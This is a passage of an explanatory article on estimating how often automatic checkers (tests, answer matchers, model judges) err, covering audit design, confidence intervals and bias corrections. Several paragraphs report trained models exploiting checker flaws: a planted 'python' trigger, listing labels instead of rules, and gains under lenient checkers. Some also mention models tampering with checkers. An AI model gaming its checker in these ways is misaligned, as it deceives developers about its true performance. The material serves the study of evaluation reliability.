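# Estimating how often an automatic checker is wrong when no gold standard exists

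## What does it mean for a checker to be wrong, and why can its errors not simply be counted?

An automatic checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without a person looking at it. Unit tests run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. Answer matchers compare the final line of a mathematical solution with a stored answer, proof checkers confirm each step of a formal proof, and language models can read an answer and judge it. AI developers use checkers to score models on benchmarks and to train them. In a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces answers, the checker accepts some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely.

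A checker can reject correct code. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change the code of real software projects, contains a task built on Flipt, an open-source program for switching software features on and off. Flipt has an operator named "is not one of", which should return true when a value is absent from a list. A bug once made it behave exactly like its opposite, "is one of". Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark's tests date from before the fix. One of them uses the operator to check whether 3 is absent from a list of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the result "false". Since 3 is not in the list, a correct operator returns "true" and fails the test.

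Anyone who reads that test can see the error, but the benchmark's results show only a failed task, just as they would if the model had written bad code.

### Two error rates and one equation

A checker's verdict, its decision to accept or reject an answer, can be wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Machine-learning papers usually call these the false positive and false negative rates, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing the checkers used in training, defines them with the same denominators. Medicine uses their complements, sensitivity (1 − *r*) and specificity (1 − *a*).

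Two more quantities describe the answers as a group. The share correct, *q*, is the proportion that are truly correct, and the pass rate, *p*, is the proportion that the checker accepts. Take 10,000 answers of which 6,000 are correct, and a checker with *a* = 5% and *r* = 10%:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Truly wrong | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
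| Total | 5,600 | 4,400 | 10,000 |

The pass rate is 56%, although 60% of the answers are correct. It has two parts, the correct answers that survive the check and the wrong ones that slip through:

*p* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

With the numbers above, *p* = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56. Collecting the terms in *q* gives *p* = *a* + *Jq*, where *J* = 1 − *a* − *r*. The acceptance gap *J*, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the checker's acceptance rate on correct answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. Here it is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect checker has *J* = 1. At *J* = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below zero the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

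A developer who runs the checker sees only the bottom row of the table, 5,600 acceptances and 4,400 rejections. That row gives a single number, *p*, but the equation has three unknowns. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that there are three parameters to estimate and the data provide only one piece of information. Very different situations therefore produce the same pass rate.

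| Share correct (*q*) | False acceptance (*a*) | False rejection (*r*) | Pass rate (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 60% | 5% | 10% | 56% |
| 70% | 0% | 20% | 56% |
| 45% | 20% | 0% | 56% |
| any value | 56% | 44% | 56% |

The last row is a checker that accepts 56% of answers regardless of their content. More answers of the same kind do not help to choose between the rows. Going from 10,000 independent answers to a million reduces the sampling uncertainty in *p* from about one percentage point either way to about a tenth of a point, but all five rows still fit.

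A training run stores far more than a pass rate, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even the full record cannot show whether a checker has accepted wrong answers. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, and compare a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, and training responds only to the verdicts, so the entire record (prompts, answers, verdicts, the model's parameters and gradients) has the same probability distribution in both. Any test for errors computed from that record must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both worlds. Knowing that errors exist does not reveal which accepted answers are wrong, either. For any rule that labels a given accepted answer as right or wrong, there is a world compatible with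 the verdicts in which the rule errs at least half the time.

The proof assumes that the record holds no evidence about correctness apart from this one checker, so it does not apply once other evidence is added. A person can provide that evidence by reading some of the answers. A second checker may also provide some, given an assumption about how its mistakes relate to those of the first.

### Different quantities under one name

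In the running example, the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (200 of 4,000), and 3.6% of accepted answers are wrong (200 of 5,600). Both figures describe the same 200 mistakes, and published work uses "false positive rate" for either one. *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* (Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie, 2022) uses the term for a third figure, false positives divided by all tests, which would be 2% here.

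The share of accepted answers that are wrong equals (1 − *q*)*a*/*p*, so it changes with the share of all answers that are correct, even when the checker stays the same. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 answers on a harder benchmark are correct, with *a* and *r* unchanged. The checker now accepts 900 correct answers and 450 wrong ones, so a third of what it accepts is wrong. Lewis and Torgerson give a real example from cattle farming, a blood test for tuberculosis that wrongly flags only 3.5% of healthy animals. In a herd where about 1% are infected, about 80% of positive results are false.

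Reports on AI checkers often mix these quantities up, so a reader should always look for the denominator. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) lists a "false positive rate" of 62% for its raw data, cut to 4% by adding tests and dropping poorly tested problems. The researchers took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and examined one accepted solution for each. Their figures are therefore the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, and the 4% represents only two programs. They did not measure what share of wrong programs the tests accepted.

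A similar slip affects false rejections. The abstract of *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts false negatives at over 38% of the responses a model generated, but the body of the paper gives that figure as a share of rejected responses. A rule-based matcher had rejected 226,000 responses, of which 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The model had produced four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so those 87,000 are less than 9% of all responses. Neither percentage is *r*, whose denominator is the number of correct responses.

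High precision can make a checker's false acceptance rate, *a*, seem lower than it is. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when three rule-based matchers accepted an answer from one strong model, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. Strong models produce few wrong answers, which alone keeps precision high, so *a* could still be above 1%. If 80% of the answers were correct and the matcher rejected 14% of those (the paper's average for correct responses), a precision of exactly 99% would mean an *a* of about 3.5%.

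### Where the errors come from

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker error in training and identifies four points where errors enter. One is the reference, the stored answer or test that the checker compares outputs against. The Flipt task is an example, and the survey cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

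Checkers also make errors when they extract the answer from the surrounding text and put it into a standard form. According to the survey, the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four matchers on correct rewrites of reference answers and found that spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures. For example, the matcher accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop.

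The comparison itself may be at fault. One of Xin's four matchers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in ten thousand. This is harmless when the answer is 12, but it means the matcher accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Test suites fail similarly if they never test the case that a program gets wrong. Repeating the check does not average out such errors because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out, a weak suite that passes a wrong program once will pass it every time.

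Gupta and Joshi's remaining point of entry is tampering, where a model has enough access to alter the checker or its surroundings.

A checker can also do exactly what its designer specified and still miss what the designer wanted. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some statements to be vacuous and others impossible to prove. In a set of logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, the checker checked only that each example had the right label. Models trained with this checker learned to list the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

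### What an error rate must state

Whether a checker is wrong depends on the target it is judged against. On the logic puzzles, the checker made no mistakes if the aim is a list of correct labels, but a great many if the aim is a rule. In the general form of the problem that Gupta and Joshi give, a mathematical solution that reaches the right number through invalid steps is correct under one target and a false acceptance under another. The target must also specify how to count cases where the checker gives no verdict. One matcher in Xin's study returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers it received and accepted all the rest. Its false rejection rate is 0% if one excludes these failures and 12.7% if one counts them as rejections. A failure should count as a rejection when it earns the answer no credit.

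A checker's error rate also depends on which answers it is given. Lewis and Torgerson stress that the accuracy of a medical test depends on the population being tested, and the same is true of checkers. Language-model judges that do fairly well on ordinary answers can fail badly on strange ones. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which responses made up of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the false acceptance rate of one judge, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6% on average. Similarly, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* notes that zero false acceptances on its generated cases does not mean zero on all possible answers. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, but the auditors had picked those tasks because a model kept failing them, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks in the benchmark. Training also shifts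 the population, since a model's answers change as it learns.

Many audits count flawed tasks rather than wrong verdicts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. That figure is neither *a* nor *r*, because it combines tests so strict that they fail good code, tests so loose that they pass incomplete code, and unclear or misleading instructions. Even a count of tasks with loose tests would not give *a* directly. Suppose 30% of tasks have tests that accept one wrong answer in ten, and the tests of all other tasks accept none. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the tasks, *a* is 3%.

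A per-task figure can also depend on how hard someone looks for errors. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a wrong program that passed the tests on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks when it had one attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying against the same tests. The larger number measures the chance that a determined search finds such a program, which matters a good deal for training but less for scoring a model that is not searching for one.

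### How large the errors are, and in which direction

With those cautions, the survey's figures show roughly how large the error rates are. The first two rows below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The third is from a test in which researchers created the wrong answers artificially. The values of *J* are calculated from the two error rates.

| Checker | False acceptance (*a*) | False rejection (*r*) | *J* |
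|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms than in mathematics, the survey's figures imply that rule-based matchers reject between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Model judges tend to accept wrong answers, though a model can also err heavily the other way, as in the third row. Test suites tend to accept too much. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. But tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were often too strict, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends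 more on what a checker compares and who built it than on the family it belongs to. This seems right, so a new checker's type is not enough to tell which way it will err.

### Consequences for scores and for training

In a benchmark score, the two kinds of error offset each other. The checker in the running example rejects 600 correct answers and accepts 200 wrong ones, so the pass rate is four points too low. The errors cancel exactly when the share of correct answers, *q*, equals *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is one third here. The pass rate is too high when *q* is below that value and too low when it is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same pattern for model judges, with a threshold of 75% for a judge that has *a* = 30% and *r* = 10%. Someone who knows *a* and *r* can solve the pass-rate equation for *q*, but the checker's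 output alone is not enough to determine either rate.

Checker errors distort comparisons between models less, provided the error rates are the same for both. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that the false acceptance term then cancels and the observed difference is *J* times the true one. A true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5 points in the running example and as 5 points under the MATH-500 judge. Equal error rates are a strong assumption, however. If a second model gets only 58% of answers right but writes them in a format the matcher handles better, *r* might fall to 5% for that model while *a* stays at 5%. Its pass rate would then be 57.2%, which ranks it above the model that was right 60% of the time.

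When a checker is used to train a model, the model may learn to trigger the checker's errors. On Gupta and Joshi's reading of the evidence, random errors mostly slow learning, because they shrink the signal by the factor *J*. Errors that a model can trigger at will are much worse. In one controlled experiment they describe, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that including the word "python" could get a wrong answer accepted. The trained model's success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an unaltered checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the model never learned to use it.

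*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on the verdicts of deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker separately scored every answer. Training with a lenient checker lowered the model's true reward in every repeat of the run. Ordinary training has no exact checker. The developer sees the pass rate, which can rise because the model produces more correct answers or because it produces more wrong answers that the checker accepts.

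## How many verdicts must people re-check, and which ones?

The most direct way to find a checker's errors is an audit, in which people read a sample of answers and decide for themselves whether each verdict was right. If we assume for now that the auditors never make mistakes, what the audit reveals depends on how many verdicts it covers and how the developer picked them.

### Random samples

The simplest design gives every answer the same chance of selection. In the running example, 6,000 of 10,000 answers are correct and the checker has *a* = 5% and *r* = 10%. A random sample of 400 would contain about 160 wrong answers, of which the checker would have accepted about 8, so the estimate of *a* is 8/160, or 5%. The 240 or so correct answers in the sample are used only to estimate *r*.

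A second sample of 400 might easily contain 4 or 12 wrongly accepted answers instead of 8. A confidence interval shows how much this matters. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes straight from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in *n* independent checks. If the auditor finds *x* errors in *n* relevant checks, the ends of the 95% interval are the two rates that satisfy

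P(*x* or more errors, if the rate is the lower end) = 2.5%

P(*x* or fewer errors, if the rate is the upper end) = 2.5%

For 8 errors in 160 checks, the interval is 2.2% to 9.6%. If the true error rate were above 9.6%, fewer than one in forty samples of 160 checks would contain 8 or fewer errors.

Many papers use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share. It works badly when errors are rare. If the auditor finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the checker is certain to be perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and measured coverage, which is how often a 95% interval contains the true value. The Wald interval was among the least accurate, with coverage sometimes far below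 95%. The exact interval and a close alternative, the Wilson interval, did better. In one of Anglin's examples, a classifier misses about 12% of 30 relevant texts. The Wald interval for the miss rate is 0.4% to 24%, and the Wilson interval is 4.5% to 28%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against Wald-type intervals for small evaluations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones. The exact interval is a safe default for an audit because its coverage never falls below 95%, though it is slightly too wide on average.

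When an audit of *n* verdicts finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *a*)^*n*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row at error rate *a*, to 5% and solving for *a*. After 300 clean checks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 clean trials as the exact requirement for a 1% rate and traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, but the two-sided exact interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% for 300 checks. A single error among the 300 would raise the one-sided limit to about 1.6%.

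The rule applies only to the group that the auditor sampled. Suppose a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 answers, and half of the 100 it rejects are correct. An auditor reads 300 of the accepted answers and finds nothing wrong. Up to 1% of the accepted answers, or 9, could be wrong, and 50 of the rejected answers are wrong. The checker could therefore have accepted as many as 9 of 59 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 15%.

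Ruling out a high rate takes far fewer checks than measuring a moderate one. For a margin of *d* either way around a rate *a*, the number of relevant checks is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*d*²

With *a* = 5% and *d* = 1 percentage point, this comes to about 1,825 checks. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number to about 7,300. If the rate is 10%, like *r* in the running example, a one-point margin requires about 3,460 checks.

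### Sampling accepted and rejected verdicts separately

Those 1,825 relevant checks must be of wrong answers, but people can't tell which answers are wrong until they read them. In the running example, 40% of answers are wrong, so a simple random sample would have to contain about 4,560 answers. The checker's verdicts are available for every answer without any human checking, so a developer can use them to divide the answers into an accepted pile and a rejected pile, then draw a random sample from each.

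Suppose the auditor reads 400 answers from each pile and finds about as many checker errors as expected, 14 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 55 correct answers among the rejected ones.

| Verdict | Audited | Verdict wrong | Share wrong | All such verdicts | Estimated errors | Estimated right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 5,600 | 196 | 5,404 |
| Rejected | 400 | 55 | 13.75% | 4,400 | 605 | 3,795 |

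The shares found wrong are not yet *a* and *r*, because their denominators are verdicts rather than wrong or correct answers. To convert them, the developer multiplies each share by the size of its pile, which fills in the last two columns. The wrong answers consist of 196 that the checker accepted and 3,795 that it rejected, so

*a* = 196/(196 + 3,795) = 4.9%

The correct answers consist of 605 rejected and 5,404 accepted, so

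*r* = 605/(605 + 5,404) = 10.1%

The estimated share correct, *q*, is 6,009/10,000, or 60.1%. All three are close to the true values of 5%, 10% and 60%. In general, if *u* is the share of accepted answers that the auditor finds wrong and *v* is the share of rejected answers found correct, then

*a* = *pu*/[*pu* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)]

*r* = (1 − *p*)*v*/[(1 − *p*)*v* + *p*(1 − *u*)]

The exact interval for 14 out of 400 is 1.9% to 5.8%. With *v* held at its estimate, those limits give a range of 2.8% to 7.9% for *a*. The corresponding range for *r* is 7.9% to 12.5%. Holding the other share fixed has little effect on these ranges. Moving *v* across its interval changes *a* by only about 0.2 percentage points either way, because the number of wrong answers in the rejected pile is large and hardly depends on *v*. Almost all the uncertainty about *a* comes from the accepted pile, and almost all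 the uncertainty about *r* comes from the rejected pile.

A developer who mainly cares about false acceptances should therefore re-check mostly accepted answers. With the running example's proportions and a large pool of answers, re-checking about 2,400 accepted answers and 400 rejected ones would measure *a* to within one point. That is about 2,800 checks, compared with about 4,560 for a simple random sample.

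Separate sampling helps more when the checker's verdicts are lopsided. On the harder benchmark described earlier, where 1,000 of 10,000 answers are correct, the checker accepts 1,350 answers, of which 450 are wrong. A random sample of 800 answers would include about 108 accepted ones, with 36 errors among them. Sampling 400 accepted and 400 rejected answers would include about 133 errors on the accepted side. However, it would weaken the estimate of *r*, since only 100 of the 8,650 rejected answers are correct. The 400 rejected answers would include four or five of those, compared with eight in the simple random sample.

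### Checking only one side, or only what looks suspicious

Audits often cover only accepted answers, because those are the ones that raise a score or reward a model. In the running example, such an audit would find the 14 errors in 400 answers and correctly estimate that 196 of all accepted answers are wrong. But *a* also depends on how many of the 4,400 rejected answers are wrong, and *r* on how many are correct. If none of them are checked, *a* could be anything from 4.3% to 100% and *r* anything from 0% to 45%. Reporting the low end of both means assuming that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

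Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when doctors do the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly on patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

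Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and clear 35 of 60 healthy patients (58% specificity). But the biopsies covered three quarters of the abnormal scans and only a tenth of the normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. Sensitivity then falls to 57% (67/117), and specificity rises to 91% (350/383). If a checker's "accept" corresponds to an abnormal scan and a correct answer to a cancer, the uncorrected audit would give an *r* of 9% instead of 43% and an *a* of 42% instead of 9%.

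This scaling is the correction Begg and Greenes published in 1983, and it is the same calculation as in the table of 400 and 400. It requires that, among answers with the same verdict, the choice of which to audit is unrelated to whether the verdict is wrong. Random selection within each pile guarantees this. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of diseased patients within each test result remains unbiased when selection depends only on that result, but that other reasons for referral can distort it.

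Suppose reviewers read the 400 accepted answers that look most doubtful, and these include 100 of the 200 errors. Applying that 25% error rate to all 5,600 accepted answers would give 1,400 errors, seven times the real number, and raise the estimate of *a* from 5% to 27%. The doubtful answers are still worth reading if reviewers count them separately. The reviewers record the 100 errors among them, then check a random 400 of the other 5,200 accepted answers. They would expect to find about 8 errors there, or 2%, which implies 104 errors among the 5,200. The total is then 204, close to the true 200.

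The correction also needs enough checks of the kind of verdict that people rarely re-check. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend doing the definitive test on a random share of patients who screened negative. In their own prostate cancer study, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, and doctors had chosen him because software spotted a lesion. No formula can use that one result to estimate reliably how many of the other 220 had cancer.

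Even a random sample gives unstable results when it contains very few errors, because each error stands for many unaudited cases. In the scan example, each missed cancer in the sample represents ten patients. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the corrected sensitivity would be 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer, and 77% if they had found two. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, a tenth of them verified, the 95% intervals for a related measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. If the auditor reads 100 of the 8,650 rejected answers on the harder benchmark, the expected number of correct ones is about 1.2. Finding none gives *r* = 0%, one gives 9%, and two gives 16%.

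### OpenAI's two audits

The SWE-bench Verified audit mentioned earlier, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered the 138 of 500 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked every issue they flagged. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) materially flawed. About 49 had tests that required particular implementation details, 26 had tests for functions missing from the task description, and 7 had other problems.

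The engineers reviewed every task in the group, so the 59.4% figure has no sampling error for tasks that o3 often failed. It supports OpenAI's argument that many of the remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. For the benchmark as a whole, the audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. If all of the other 362 tasks were flawed too, the share would be 88.8%. That upper figure is implausible, but the audit's design gives no way to choose a value in between.

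A modest random sample of the other 362 tasks would have helped. If engineers had reviewed 60 of them and found no flaws, the rule of three would put the flawed share of the 362 at no more than about 5%, or 18 tasks. The overall figure would then lie between 16.4% and about 20%.

The selection also favours one kind of flaw. Tests that reject good code make a model fail, which puts the task into the audit. Tests that accept bad code make the task easier to pass, so it is less likely to be among the 138. This may be why neither of the two main categories the engineers reported involves tests that are too loose. The audit is evidence that false rejections were common on hard tasks, but it provides very little evidence about false acceptances. The unreviewed tasks may also contain over-strict tests. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training, and a model that remembers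 the expected details can pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail.

For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI began with an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks. It flagged 286, and only those received a deeper review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. (The gap between the two is a disagreement between auditors rather than a sampling error.)

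This is a better way to search for flaws, because the filter examined every task and looked for loose tests as well as strict ones. The engineers named low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. But the design has the same gap as the first audit when used to estimate the total. Both percentages count all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, and no one checked whether they are. If 5% of those tasks were broken, the overall figure would rise by three points. Checking a random sample of unflagged tasks would have measured what the filter missed.

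Someone without a filter can draw tasks at random. The blog post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, done with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The audit found many tests that barely exercised the required function. OpenAI's method would tend to miss these because it selects tasks that a model fails. However, a sample of 100 is small: if 30 of the tasks were broken, the exact interval for the whole benchmark would be 21% to 40%. A commenter on the post reported an audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range involves no sampling error and presumably reflects how strictly one judges ambiguous tasks.

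All of these audits count tasks, so none of them gives *a* or *r*.

### Two audits of random samples

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) audited individual verdicts. In its benchmark, models repair programs that contain planted bugs, and unit tests determine whether each repair, or patch, succeeds. To estimate how often the tests accept a bad patch, the researchers took 24 passing patches from each of nine models and submitted all 216 to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with fuller sets of hidden tests for the same problems. LeetCode rejected 4 (1.85%, with an exact confidence interval of 0.5% to 4.7%).

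The 1.85% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate. Converting it to *a* requires the pass rate. The nine models passed about 72% of the benchmark's tasks on average. If that held for the sampled problems and every failing patch was truly wrong, *a* would be about 4.5%. The researchers sampled only patches that differed from the reference solution, since an identical patch could not be wrong, so the share of wrong patches among all passing patches is probably lower than 1.85%. They sent no failing patches to LeetCode, so *r* cannot be estimated from this exercise.

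In a separate check, experts read 100 randomly chosen passing patches and found no errors. The paper takes this as evidence that passing the tests is a reliable signal. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 3% of passing patches being wrong. If 1.85% were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no wrong patches about 15% of the time.

An audit can also test whether the error rate is below a fixed limit instead of estimating it. Factories do this when they inspect part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it, which is called acceptance sampling. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 163,016 AI transcripts, each labelled by whether it contains a statement the model knows to be false. The transcripts fall into 28 families by source, and the researchers tested whether at most 5% of the labels in each family were wrong.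 They drew a fresh random sample, excluding the transcripts they had used to choose their label filters, and had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 judge each sampled transcript again.

A family meets the standard if its sample contains so few wrong labels that the result would be very unlikely at a true rate of 5%. For one family tested alone, "very unlikely" could mean a probability below 5%, and 59 clean rows would be enough, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With many families, some would probably pass by luck, so the researchers divided the 5% probability threshold by 29, a Bonferroni correction. This lowers the threshold to 0.17% and raises the requirement to 125 clean rows.

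Every family except DolusChat passed. Fable found 5 wrong labels among the 299 it checked there, or 1.7%. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 0.24%, slightly above the threshold. DolusChat would have passed with four. The sample was too small to rule out an error rate above 5% at such a strict standard, but the failure does not mean that the rate is that high. The researchers removed the five rows, but any similar errors outside the sample remain.

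Hollinsworth and colleagues also describe sampling rows until the claim held, which can weaken the guarantee. Repeating an ordinary binomial test as the data come in, and stopping at the first pass, gives the claim extra chances to pass by luck. Fixing the sample size in advance avoids this, as does using a test designed for repeated looks. They also combined the family results, weighted by size, into an overall estimate of 0.74% wrong labels, with an interval of 0.57% to 0.99%.

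### Several answers to one task

The intervals above assume that the checks are independent. This assumption often fails for AI benchmarks, because developers collect several answers to each task and run the same tests on all of them. If the Flipt test from the previous section rejects one correct program, it will reject other correct programs for the same reason, so an auditor who reads eight answers to that task learns little more than from reading one.

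The design effect measures the loss. When a sample contains *m* answers to each task, correlation inflates the variance of the estimate by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between errors on answers to the same task. It is 0 if one error says nothing about the next answer, and 1 if the checker is always wrong on all of a task's answers or on none. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

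Suppose an auditor reads 400 wrong answers, eight from each of 50 tasks, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 400 checks are as precise as about 89 independent ones. For a 5% error rate, the margin of error grows from about 2.1 percentage points to 4.5. Reading more answers from the same 50 tasks would hardly help, because the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of tasks divided by *ρ*, which is 100 here. One answer from each of 400 tasks would give 400 independent checks.

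Correlation between answers to the same task also weakens the rule of three. If 300 checks that found no errors cover six answers to each of 50 tasks, the same correlation as before makes them equivalent to about 86 independent checks, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 3.5%.

Correlation this large occurs in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions on two popular benchmarks could make standard errors more than three times as large. Since variance is the square of the standard error, that is a design effect above 9. Tasks can also be related, since OpenAI notes that the original SWE-bench drew its tasks from only 12 software projects, and tests from one project may be written in similar ways. The LeetCode sample may have a milder version of this problem, because patches from different models could be repairs of the same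 program. If so, its interval is somewhat too narrow.

Anglin found that when grouped data have few groups, analysts need to both reduce the sample to its effective size and replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the *t* distribution, based on the number of groups. If each task is a group, the multiplier is 2.26 with 10 tasks. With 50 tasks it is 2.01, a negligible difference from 1.96.

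The formula also covers repeated checks of a single answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had model judges rate each item ten times. On one benchmark, VerifyBench, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When the auditor is a model like these judges, rating the same answers again adds little information, and checking answers to new tasks is a better use of the budget.

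## What if the people or models doing the re-checking are also wrong?

Auditors overlook bugs, misread instructions and mistake unusual solutions for wrong ones. Suppose an auditor calls 3% of correct answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers correct. In the running example, 200 of the 5,600 accepted answers are wrong, or 3.6%. An auditor who read all 5,600 would catch 194 of the 200 but also call 162 of the 5,400 correct answers wrong. The auditor would report 356 errors, or 6.4%. If the checker were perfect, the same auditor would still report that 3% of its acceptances were wrong.

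The overstatement is this large because the checker accepted 27 correct answers for every wrong one, and re-checkers can mistakenly mark any of those correct answers as wrong.

### Correcting for the auditor's errors

Let *f* be the share of correct answers that the auditor calls wrong, and *g* the share of wrong answers that the auditor calls correct. If *u* is the true share of accepted answers that are wrong, the auditor reports

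*u*′ = *u*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

This has the same form as the pass-rate equation, with the auditor in the checker's place. Someone who knows *f* and *g* can solve it:

*u* = (*u*′ − *f*)/(1 − *f* − *g*)

Here that gives (6.4% − 3%)/0.94, or 3.6%. In the rejected pile, where the auditor looks for correct answers, *f* and *g* swap roles. The auditor reports that 15.8% of rejected answers are correct, and the correction recovers the true 13.6%. Without correction, the audit would put *a* at 8.8% instead of 5% and *r* at 11.7% instead of 10%.

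The result depends heavily on *f*, the auditor's false-alarm rate. If the developer assumes 3% but the real rate is 2%, the corrected share is 2.5%. If the real rate is 4%, the corrected share is 4.6%. By the sample-size formula for audits, measuring a 3% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,120 answers already known to be correct, which is more than the total number of answers in many audits.

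The correction also assumes that the auditor's average error rates hold within each pile. This assumption fails when the auditor and the checker tend to be wrong about the same answers. Of the 4,000 wrong answers in the example, the auditor misses 120. Suppose all 120 are among the 200 that the checker accepted, perhaps because the bug is in a case that neither tested, and all 180 of the auditor's false alarms are on correct answers that the checker rejected. The auditor then finds only 80 errors among the accepted answers, or 1.4%, which the correction turns into −1.7%. Without the correction, the audit gives an *a* of 2.0% and an *r* of 7.1%, so the checker now looks better than it is, even though the auditor's average accuracy hasn't changed.

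Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive formulas that separate the two effects. Translated from medical terms, they are

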